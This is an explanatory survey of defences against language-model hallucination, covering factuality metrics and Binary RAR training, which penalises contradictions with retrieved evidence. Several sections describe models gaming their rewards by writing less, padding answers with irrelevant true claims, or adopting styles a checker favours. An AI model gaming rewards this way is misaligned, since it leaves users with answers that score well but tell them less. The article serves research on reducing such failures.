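# Penalising contradictions with retrieved evidence as a defence against hallucination in language models

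## What it means to check a model's text against retrieved evidence

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It learns to do this from large amounts of text, and learns many facts in the process. Researchers call what it can state from its trained weights alone its parametric knowledge. But this training favours likely text, and a likely sentence can be false. A model will give the birthplace of an obscure chemist just as confidently whether or not its training data contained one. A false statement of this kind is usually called a hallucination. One family of defences fetches passages, called retrieved evidence, from the web or from a collection such as Wikipedia. A model called the checker compares the text with these passages, and whatever they contradict is penalised or corrected.

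### Two failures under one name

The meaning of "hallucination" has shifted. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any part of a summary that the source document did not support, even if that part was true. Later, as models began answering open questions with no document attached, it came to mean a false statement about the world.

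The same sentence can be a hallucination under one of these usages and not under another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model given the statement that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summarisation would probably count that as a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on question answering would not, because it is true.

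A model's text can conflict with a supplied source or with the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) calls the first a failure of faithfulness and the second a failure of factuality. Faithfulness is agreement with the supplied text, whether or not that text is true. In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The answer "Paris" is true but unfaithful, while "Mars" would be faithful but false. *HalluLens* measures hallucination only against the user's input and the model's training data. By that definition, a model whose training stopped in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games is out of date but not hallucinating. That may be a fair description of the model, but the user still gets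 a wrong answer.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checks separately whether a cited work exists and whether it supports the claim attached to it. One of its examples cites SimpleQA, a real set of test questions, as covering time-sensitive knowledge, but SimpleQA's designers required answers that do not change over time.

"Hallucination" covers any fluent statement that is false or has no basis in its sources, so a hallucination figure means little unless readers know which of the two the researchers counted. Liu and colleagues make the same complaint about claims that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%".

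### Retrieval-augmented generation

The most familiar use of retrieved text is to show it to the model before it writes. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave this method its name. Their system works in three steps:

1. The user's question serves as a query. A retriever converts it into a vector (a list of numbers standing for its meaning) and finds the passages whose vectors match it best. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and took the best five or ten.
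2. The system joins those passages to the question.
3. The model writes its answer with both in view.

Retrieval helps a model write more factual text. Lewis and colleagues had a model with retrieval and a similar model without it write quiz questions, then asked people to compare 452 pairs. The judges found the retrieval model's question more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other model's more factual in 7.1%.

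Retrieved passages influence the answer but do not determine it. On one set of questions, the system was still right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer, presumably by drawing on knowledge stored in its parameters. False beliefs stored there can also enter the answer. Li and Flanigan (2024) point out in *RAC* that a model can go wrong even when the retrieved passages are entirely correct, because irrelevant material in them misleads it or because what it learned in training overrides them.

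Retrieval-augmented generation gives the retrieved passages to the model that writes the text, while a separate check gives them to the checker. A system can do either or both.

### Three verdicts

A checker usually works on atomic claims, which are single checkable statements extracted from a longer answer, because one sentence can mix supported and unsupported information. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found such a mix in 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT. For each claim, the checker determines whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it, or does not mention it.

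The scheme comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed some 2,500 online workers the captions of photographs, without the photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. If the caption describes two dogs running through a field, it is definitely true that there are animals outdoors, it might be true that puppies are running to catch a stick, and it is definitely false that pets are sitting on a couch. The collection has 570,152 sentence pairs, and the labels for these three cases are entailment, neutral and contradiction.

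*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) applied the three-way split to fact-checking. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia, and others then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The main change was that the annotator or program had to find the relevant sentence instead of being given it. A lack of retrieved evidence is therefore ambiguous, because it may mean that no source covers the claim or that the search missed one that does.

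Deciding whether a source contradicts a claim or is merely silent on it also takes some judgement. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators that a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, since a person can hold two citizenships. Min and colleagues leaned the other way when a model listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films. Faye's Wikipedia page and the film's did not mention each other, and because Min and colleagues expected the source to be complete, they classed the mismatch as a page-level contradiction. Both decisions seem reasonable, but they rest on different assumptions about how much the source should contain, and a checker has to make such an assumption for every claim it reads.

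The share of claims that pass a check can depend heavily on how it treats claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), annotators compared 320 claims from model answers with Google search results and judged 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and the remaining 42% or so inconclusive. About 97% of these claims would pass a check that rejects only contradicted claims, but only 55% would pass one that requires support.

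Neither standard is the same as truth. A true claim may be too obscure for the search to confirm, and an invented one may be too obscure for the search to contradict. Bang and colleagues describe a model praising the collections of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, a claim that few web pages are likely to contradict. A false claim can also be supported if the source is wrong. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article that said a film had won several awards for its director's debut, where a table listed one.

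### One answer, several scores

Suppose a model writes a short biography of a chemist, and a checker extracts five claims from it. The evidence supports two of them, that she was born in Bergen and that she studied at Uppsala. It contradicts a third, that she won a certain medal in 1962, because the retrieved passage gives the year as 1964. It does not mention the other two, that she played the cello and that she had two sons.

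The evidence supports two of the five claims, a share of 0.4, and contradicts one, which leaves a share of 0.8 without a contradiction. An all-or-nothing contradiction score is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction anywhere in the answer and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use this all-or-nothing score as a training reward, which they call Binary RAR.

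The scores respond quite differently when the answer changes:

| Version of the answer | Claims | Supported claims | Share supported | Share not contradicted | All-or-nothing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Medal claim deleted | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Medal year corrected | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined | 1 |

Deleting the claim about the medal raises the all-or-nothing score from its minimum to its maximum, although half of the remaining claims have no support. Correcting the year gives the same score. So does abstention, which means answering "I don't know" or leaving out a doubtful claim, because an answer with no claims has nothing to contradict. The share of supported claims distinguishes deletion from correction, but it is undefined for an empty answer because it would be zero divided by zero.

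The number of hallucinations in the example also depends on the definition. Liu and colleagues count a claim only when it is false according to their chosen reference, and they classify claims that the reference doesn't settle as unknown. By that definition the original biography contains one hallucination, whereas counting every unsupported claim gives three.

### FActScore and VeriScore

Two measures, FActScore and the hallucination rate, recur throughout the research. Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which is the share of an answer's atomic claims that a chosen source supports, averaged over answers. This share is called factual precision, and Chen and colleagues define the hallucination rate for long answers as one minus it. Min and colleagues don't claim to measure truth in general, only support from a source that readers trust, in their case Wikipedia. They asked three systems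 for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

FActScore leaves abstentions out of the average. ChatGPT declined to answer for 14.2% of the people it was asked about, and Min and colleagues presume that this raised its precision. They acknowledge that a model can improve its score by refusing more often or writing less. FActScore does not measure coverage, which is how much of the necessary information an answer contains.

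VeriScore, from Song and colleagues, extracts only claims that someone could verify, so a line comparing a plant pigment to a superhero's cape does not count against the model. It merges "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single "unsupported" verdict. Precision P is the share of claims that are supported, and recall R is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. The final score is their harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if no claim is supported.

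With K = 4, the chemist's original biography has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.44. Deleting the medal raises the F1 to 0.5, correcting the year instead raises it to 0.67, and answering "I don't know" scores 0. Cutting the biography down to its two supported claims also gives 0.67, so even this measure cannot distinguish the corrected answer from the heavily pruned one.

The measures also differ in whether they reward adding an uncertain claim. Adding a sixth claim with a 30% chance of support to the original biography would, on average, lower precision from 0.4 to about 0.38 but raise F1 from 0.44 to 0.46. Adding a claim can never raise the all-or-nothing score.

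The weak point is K, which Song and colleagues set to the median number of claims that models produce in a given domain. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) objects that this does not reflect how many claims a complete answer should have. It instead reports precision and the number of supported claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) keeps VeriScore but sets K to the median number of *supported* claims, which is usually a lower target. F1 scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

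### Where a check can act

A model's text can be checked against evidence at three stages. During training, the result of the check is used as a reward, as in Chen and colleagues' work. During writing, the check can stop or revise a sentence before the next one begins. Li and Flanigan describe an earlier system, EVER, that generates and corrects answers this way. After writing, the check covers the complete answer, as in Li and Flanigan's own method, RAC. This last approach is called post-hoc fact-checking, and it requires no change to the model.

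The training route relies on reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates it with a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random, earns a point whenever the room is near the target temperature, and gradually settles on the behaviour that earns points. With a language model, the action is a whole answer, and the score usually arrives once, at the end. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training too hard for the score can make the model lose other abilities or produce answers that score well without being good, so developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the model's output drifts from that of the original model. Preference tuning is a simpler alternative that uses pairs of answers to the same question and trains the model to favour the one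 marked as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to do this without reinforcement learning. When the goal is factual accuracy, a checker can mark which answer is better.

Researchers have combined these parts in four main ways. Some would penalise any contradiction during training but not claims that the evidence doesn't mention. Others would reward supported content, because a model can avoid contradictions by saying very little. A third group would check the text as the model writes it, before one mistake can lead to another, and a fourth would leave the model unchanged and correct the finished text. They disagree about whether training makes models more accurate or only makes them say less, how reliable the checker is, and whether checking during generation works better than checking afterwards. They also disagree about what to do when the retrieved text is wrong,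 or when it is right and the model ignores it.

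## The case for penalising any contradiction during training

Training a model to state fewer falsehoods often makes it less useful, because its answers become shorter or vaguer. Chen and colleagues designed Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward) to avoid this. An answer that conflicts anywhere with the retrieved evidence scores 0, and every other answer scores 1, whatever its length or style. The reward therefore doesn't favour one passing answer over another, so training should remove the errors without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. The first version of the work appeared in October 2025, and the ICML 2026 version adds a theoretical argument for this claim.

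### From a user's question to a reward

The training questions come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, select those that called for checkable facts. For each question they ran a Google search in advance and stored up to ten web pages, and they discarded any question with fewer than three reliable ones. During training, each new answer goes through these steps:

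1. A program cuts the stored pages into chunks of 512 tokens (words or fragments of words). It picks eight with BM25, a ranking formula that favours passages sharing words with the query, especially rare words.
2. The checker reads the question, the whole answer and the eight chunks. It is Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the two models in training, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. All three are open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the numbers give their size in billions of parameters.
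3. The checker writes a brief reason and a score of 0 or 1.

The checker is instructed to give 0 only for a clear factual contradiction, such as a wrong date, name or outcome. It does not penalise a response for leaving something out or for adding something that the passages do not mention. This method is simpler than VeriScore because it does not extract claims.

The stored pages limit what the checker can catch. Chen and colleagues found them by searching with a reference answer that another model had written, and did not search again for each new answer. The pages therefore tend to cover only what the reference answer covered. If the reference answer about a chemist discusses only her career, and the model in training adds that she had two sons, the pages probably won't mention them and the claim will pass whether or not it is true. However, using stored pages means that training needs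 far fewer searches. A typical run has 2,000 steps with 128 answers each, so a new search for every answer would mean about a quarter of a million searches.

### Learning from eight answers at a time

The scores change the model through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares a model's answers with one another. The model writes eight answers to the same question, and each answer's reward is measured against the group's average. The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the advantage has a simple form, which *Goldilocks RL* (2026) writes out:

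advantage = (r − p) / √(p(1 − p))

Here r is the answer's reward and p is the share of answers that pass. If three of the eight pass, p is 0.375, so each passing answer has an advantage of about +1.29 and each failing answer has one of about −0.77. If only one passes, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success has a strong effect.

If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, no answer scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the question. This makes the method fairly tolerant of bad searches. When the stored pages are unrelated to the question, a score that requires support penalises true claims that lack a source. Under Binary RAR, every answer passes and the question has no effect. The same property wastes effort on hard questions, because if only one answer in twenty passes, a group of eight contains no passing answer about two times in three.

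An all-or-nothing score is also harder to earn when an answer makes more claims. Suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting the evidence. An answer with ten claims then passes about 60% of the time, and one with twenty claims only 36%. A fully correct answer also loses its whole reward if the checker wrongly flags one claim, which is more likely in a longer answer. The reward alone therefore encourages the model to say less, so training needs something to counteract this.

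### What the ideal result would look like

The counterweight is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Training aims to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the new model's probability distribution over answers and π₀ is the original model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y generated by the new model, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

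Calculus gives the distribution that maximises this quantity, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation. For a fixed question, add a multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, then set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

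where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same result by another route. The quantity being maximised equals β(log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)), which is largest when π and π* are identical, so there is only one optimum.

With a reward of 0 or 1, the formula multiplies the probability of every passing answer by exp(1/β) and that of every contradicting answer by 1. Dividing by Z then makes the contradicting answers less likely than before. The relative odds of any two passing answers stay the same, so if the original model was twice as likely to write one as the other, the new model is too. Chen and colleagues argue that, in this sense, their method preserves the distribution of error-free answers.

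Suppose 60% of the original model's answers to a question contradict the evidence, and β is 0.5. The factor exp(1/β) is then about 7.39, which raises the weight of the passing answers from 0.4 to about 2.96. The contradicting answers keep their weight of 0.6, so they make up 0.6/3.56 of the total, or about 17%.

Training preserves the odds between individual passing answers, but the overall mix of answers can still change. Suppose the model initially writes detailed answers 80% of the time, of which 30% pass, and brief answers 20% of the time, of which 80% pass, so that 40% of all answers pass. At the optimum with β at 0.5, brief answers make up 34% of the total, and their share approaches 40% as β approaches zero. The model becomes terser because its detailed answers contained more mistakes, even though no detailed passing answer has become less likely relative to a brief passing one.

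*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives a formula for the distribution at which GRPO settles. It does not exactly match this optimum, so the 17% in the example is not a forecast. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that with 0/1 rewards GRPO settles at a higher success rate than the original model's. The reasoning about the relative odds of passing answers should also carry over, because all passing answers in a group have the same advantage.

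A bigger gap between theory and practice is that the formula assumes the model can raise the probability of correct answers separately for every question. The checker's scores show which answers pass on training questions, but on a new question the model has no checker and can use only what it has already learned. With the β of 0.003 used in the experiments, the formula predicts almost no contradicting answers, yet the trained models still made many mistakes on test questions.

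### Why "I don't know" earns full marks

The usual reward for question answering gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess never does worse than abstaining. Binary RAR reverses this by always giving "I don't know" a reward of 1, because it contradicts nothing. If the model has a 20% chance of being right and the evidence would contradict a wrong answer, a guess earns 0.2 on average, while abstaining earns 1.

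By that arithmetic the model should also abstain when it is 95% sure, because 1 is still more than 0.95. The drift penalty prevents this. The original model rarely says "I don't know", so saying it everywhere would be a large change. Abstaining gains 0.8 on the question where the model is usually wrong and only 0.05 on the one where it is nearly always right. Chen and colleagues reason that the model can therefore raise its reward with the least drift by keeping the confident answers and expressing uncertainty elsewhere. They also note that their starting models had already been through full training and could express uncertainty.

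The results on short questions fit this account. PopQA contains questions about people, places and other subjects of varying fame, and GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. Among the PopQA questions it did answer, it got 40.2% right, up from 22.3% before training. For GPQA the share was 60.9%, up from 49.4%.

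These figures imply that correct answers fell from about 20% to 18% of all questions on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. For each right answer lost, about eighteen wrong answers disappeared on PopQA and about five on GPQA. Many users would accept the trade on PopQA, but the one on GPQA is less clearly good. Neither result matches the ideal formula, under which both correct answers and abstentions should have become more common. The model seems to have learned when to abstain without learning more of the answers. When Chen and colleagues made it answer every question, its accuracy rose only from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA.

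### Results against other kinds of training

Chen and colleagues compared Binary RAR with four alternatives. Supervised tuning trains the model to imitate answers with high VeriScores, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses VeriScore to decide which of two answers to favour. The other two use reinforcement learning with a different reward, which is a general quality grade from a language model judge in one and VeriScore in the other. Researchers at Meta also built a reward on VeriScore in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

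The long-form hallucination rate below is the share of claims without support, averaged over a set of biography prompts and WildHallucinations, a set of prompts about real people, places and things, many of them obscure. The short-form rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly, averaged over PopQA and GPQA. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to a rival system's, adjusted for answer length.

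| Model and training | Long-form hallucination (%) | Short-form hallucination (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Supervised tuning | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| Judge model's grade | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 |
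| Supervised tuning | 63.8 | 69.2 | 41.2 |
| DPO | 58.7 | 68.5 | 39.6 |
| Judge model's grade | 68.1 | 67.2 | 42.3 |
| VeriScore reward | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 |
| Binary RAR | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 |

Binary RAR has the lowest hallucination rates on both models and does not lower either model's AlpacaEval score by much. Rewarding general quality made long answers less factual, which suggests that the judge gave more credit for detail than for accuracy. In one example from Chen and colleagues, correcting a factual error raised the judge's grade by only 0.1.

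In the first version of the paper by Chen and colleagues, the abstract mixes relative and percentage-point reductions. It reports a 39.3% reduction in long-form hallucination, which is a relative fall from 61.9 to 37.5. It also reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers on PopQA and GPQA, but these are percentage-point falls, from 71.2% to 26.8% of questions on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA. The equivalent relative falls are about 62% and 43%. The ICML abstract uses relative figures throughout and gives 54.4% for short answers.

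The best evidence for the method comes from the biographies. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The evidence did not support nearly all of the roughly 16 claims that disappeared. A model that merely shortened its answers would have lost more correct claims.

It is less clear how much of this is due to the all-or-nothing reward. On the 8B model, Binary RAR lowered long-form hallucination by 24.4 points, the VeriScore reward by 21.3 and DPO by 8.5. DPO also relies on VeriScore, but it learns from a fixed set of answers that the original model wrote, while reinforcement learning keeps scoring new ones. Either factual reward therefore gives most of the improvement on long answers, as long as the model trains on its own fresh answers. On WildHallucinations the two rewards are nearly equal, at 29.5% and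 29.2%. Binary RAR has a clearer advantage on long answers from the 4B model, on short questions and on AlpacaEval. The advantage on short questions comes partly from the scoring, since "I don't know" scores 1 under Binary RAR and 0 under VeriScore.

The long-form test also counts claims that the evidence doesn't mention as hallucinations, but the training reward doesn't penalise them. So a rate of 37.5% doesn't mean that 37.5% of the claims are false, and the drop from 61.9% doesn't show how many contradictions went away. The mismatch strengthens the result in one respect, because Binary RAR still did better than the VeriScore reward, which extracted and checked claims with the same instructions as the test. Perhaps a model makes both contradicted and unmentioned claims mostly about things it knows little about, so learning to hold back on those topics removes both.

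Other groups have had mixed results. In a re-run for *Only Say What You Know*, Binary RAR raised average VeriScore from 61.51 to 68.10 on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 65.63 to 65.76 on Qwen3-8B. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five other methods of training for factual accuracy and could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them.

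### When the drift penalty is too weak

A model can cheat this reward by giving vaguer or shorter answers if β is too small, although Chen and colleagues write in a plain-language summary of the ICML version that it cannot. In their experiments with β at 0.001, the model produced very short answers with little information. These earned the reward and lowered the hallucination rate, but the AlpacaEval win rate dropped. Raising β to 0.003 was enough to keep the answers informative.

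A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a small change could matter. Suppose one version of the model writes detailed answers that pass 99% of the time, with a drift of 1 from the original model. Another always gives a safe one-line reply that the original would have given one time in a thousand, a drift of log 1,000, or about 6.9. The detailed version scores 0.99 − β and the one-line version scores 1 − 6.9β. The one-line version scores higher whenever β is below about 0.0017, so it scores higher at 0.001 but lower at 0.003.

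*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes a similar collapse under a related reward that penalised unsupported sentences. In early runs on a different model, answers shrank sharply within a few training steps. The remedy was a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

Dymetman argues that 0/1 rewards carry this risk in general. In theory, as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the original model with its failing answers removed and the variety of its passing answers intact. A real model may be unable to represent that distribution but can easily learn to repeat a few safe answers. Dymetman demonstrates this with a toy model that writes strings of three symbols. A string passes if its first and last symbols match, but the model generates each symbol from only the previous one. Training put 97% of the probability on three of the nine passing strings when β was 0.2, and on a single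 string when β was 0.1.

At that point the odds are no longer preserved. A language model is far more flexible than this toy model, so the example doesn't indicate how strong the effect would be in practice. It does show that the theoretical guarantee depends on the model being able to reach the optimum, and that weakening the drift penalty can leave the model further from it.

### Three other rewards

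Chen and colleagues also tried three variations on the reward, to find out which parts of their design mattered:

- **VeriScore turned into 0 or 1.** An answer earned 1 if its VeriScore reached 0.5. The reward remained sensitive to writing style, and the model became less useful.
- **The share of claims not contradicted.** Like Binary RAR, this does not penalise unmentioned claims, but it gives partial credit. The model began to produce statements that were true but less relevant, and its AlpacaEval result fell.
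- **A rating from 0 to 10.** The same checker judged the whole answer but graded it on a scale. The model learned to write in styles that the checker happened to favour.

The second variation comes closest to isolating the all-or-nothing rule. The chemist's biography, with its wrong medal year, scores 0.8 on this measure. Adding five safe but irrelevant claims would raise the score to 0.9 without fixing the mistake. Under Binary RAR the padded answer still earns 0, and the model can earn the reward only by removing or correcting the mistake. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in the full VeriScore reward, where models gained by adding irrelevant facts or falling back on general statements that are trivially true.

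They conclude that the method works because it judges the answer as a whole and gives no partial credit. The three variations support this, since neither a 0/1 score based on VeriScore nor a graded score for the whole answer was enough. But Binary RAR has no defence of its own against general statements either, because a general answer that passes gets the same reward as a specific one. It only removes the extra reward for being general, and relies on the drift penalty for any further protection.

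### How far the model's skills survive

Chen and colleagues tested general ability on ten benchmarks. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 61.6 to 62.2 after training with Binary RAR, but fell to 59.6 when trained with the VeriScore reward instead. Qwen3-4B's average fell from 58.7 to 58.2 with Binary RAR and to 57.5 with VeriScore.

The small rise on the 8B model came mostly from BBH, a set of reasoning problems, which rose from 62.4 to 66.4, and from the coding test HumanEval, which rose from 83.5 to 86.1. All three tests of instruction following fell slightly: AlpacaEval from 54.7 to 53.9, Arena-Hard from 18.7 to 17.9 and IFEval from 87.2 to 85.2. On the 4B model, BBH and HumanEval both fell, BBH by 2.4 points. Differences of this size may well be chance, and the safest reading is that the model lost little.

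Some of the ten tests were unlikely to show damage. The training questions had little to do with mathematics or code, and most of the methods barely changed the scores in those subjects. The ten also include PopQA and GPQA, but in the version where the model must answer, so the average does not count what users lose when the model abstains more often. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are more demanding because they judge long, open-ended answers. The VeriScore reward lowered the 8B model's score by 12.5 points on AlpacaEval and 3.8 on Arena-Hard, while Binary RAR lowered each by 0.8.

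Chen and colleagues also used the benchmarks to choose the model. They stopped training if a benchmark of usefulness fell by more than 10%, then reported results on the same benchmarks as evidence that the model had kept its skills. This rule screens out runs, or later parts of runs, in which skills decline. But it cannot explain the whole difference between the two rewards, because the VeriScore run was stopped after 1,000 steps to limit the damage and still lost a good deal on AlpacaEval, while Binary RAR typically ran for 2,000. A cleaner test would measure the finished model on tasks that were not used to decide when to stop.

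## The case for rewarding supported content

Binary RAR gives the same reward to a text with one wrong date as to one with twenty invented facts, and the same reward to "I don't know" as to a full and correct biography. Several research groups think a training reward should reflect these differences. Most split the text into claims and give credit for each one the evidence supports, and some add credit for relevance or the amount of information.

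Partial credit helps most on hard questions, where every answer in a group may fail under Binary RAR, leaving the model nothing to learn from. A claim-level score still ranks an answer with one mistake above an equally long answer with five, so training can make the better answer more likely.

### Preference tuning on factuality scores

Early work used preference tuning. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), the model writes several answers to each prompt and a program scores them, using FActScore in one version. The scores determine which answer in each pair is preferred for direct preference optimization (DPO), so nobody has to label answers by hand.

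In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked why the usual training that turns a text predictor into an assistant often leads it to make more false statements. They found that training on unfamiliar facts can encourage a model to hallucinate, so for factual questions they had the model imitate its own earlier answers instead of human-written ones. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), ranking answers to those questions by the share of their claims that were supported.

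On biographies, Lin and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model reached a FActScore of 47.9, against 42.3 with ordinary training. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt both models, the lead shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Most of the lead in the published results was there before DPO, but most of the lead in the rebuilt models appeared during DPO, so it isn't clear which stage matters more. On general helpfulness, the rebuilt version of Lin and colleagues' model won only 37.7% of comparisons with the ordinarily trained one, down from the 51.2% originally reported. Amatya and colleagues had to use their own reward models because the originals were unreleased, which may explain part of the gap.

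The preferred answer in a pair can still contain false sentences, and DPO on whole answers makes those more likely too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by training only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses simple factuality labels to correct pairs in which the preferred answer is the less factual one.

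### Meta's three-part reward

The Meta researchers behind *Learning to Reason for Factuality* replaced DPO's fixed set of answers with new ones, scored throughout training. They found that factual precision alone was a poor target, because the model could raise it by writing less. Their reward for a correctly formatted answer is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ

Here T is the number of claims VeriScore extracts, and F is the number of those it marks as supported. J is 1 if a judge model rates the answer better than a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. A badly formatted answer scores −1.

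The first term is precision, with 1 added to prevent division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before. The third discourages irrelevant content. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

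The researchers had Llama 4 write 7,000 questions that resembled real user requests and required factual knowledge. They used 3,000 to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason in writing before answering, by having it imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers. They used the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO, with four answers to each question. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per answer, far too slow for reinforcement learning, but running its steps in parallel cut that to under five seconds.

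The table shows averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is how often OpenAI's GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
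| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The researchers chose the model in the fourth row as their main model. Its hallucination rate, counting every unsupported claim, fell from 55.0% to 31.9%, while the number of supported claims rose by 23%. That increase is the best evidence for this approach, because a model that only deleted doubtful claims could not produce it. The model had no search engine while answering, so the extra facts must have come from knowledge stored in its parameters. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, for example, the trained model no longer named a false founder and added the street address. DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate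 was only 37.8%.

The main model doesn't use the detail term, since its λ is zero. Amatya and colleagues point out that the first term already favours longer answers. If every claim is supported, the term gives 0.5 for one claim, 0.75 for three and 0.95 for twenty. The 1 that prevents division by zero therefore also rewards length, which probably explains why precision "only" produced more supported claims.

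No human checked these results, although the researchers used a different judge and the original VeriScore for the final tests. Amatya and colleagues tried the reward for about a tenth of the published training steps, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, but the number of supported claims fell slightly on both. A run this short is weak evidence about the full method.

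### Credit for sound reasoning and for abstaining

Meta's reward gives almost nothing for "I don't know", because an answer without claims scores 0 on the first two terms. Two other designs, both for questions with short, known answers, assign an explicit score to abstaining.

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, also score the model's written reasoning, because a model can reach the right answer through invented steps. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into atomic facts and compares them with passages from a knowledge base. The reward is the sum of three parts:

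- **Format:** +1 if the output has the required structure, −1 if not.
- **Answer:** +2 if correct, +1 for a refusal, −1 if wrong.
- **Reasoning:** the share of facts in the reasoning that the knowledge base supports, from 0 to 1.

They tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on 300 SimpleQA questions. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, but refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, so correct answers stayed at about 1.7%. The reasoning score contributed little. With only the format and reasoning parts of the reward, 80.7% of answers were wrong, compared with 60.7% with only the format and answer parts. Changing the reward for a refusal from +1 to −1 brought wrong answers back up to 78.7%. On a Chinese version of the test, adding the reasoning score to the format and answer parts raised wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3%.

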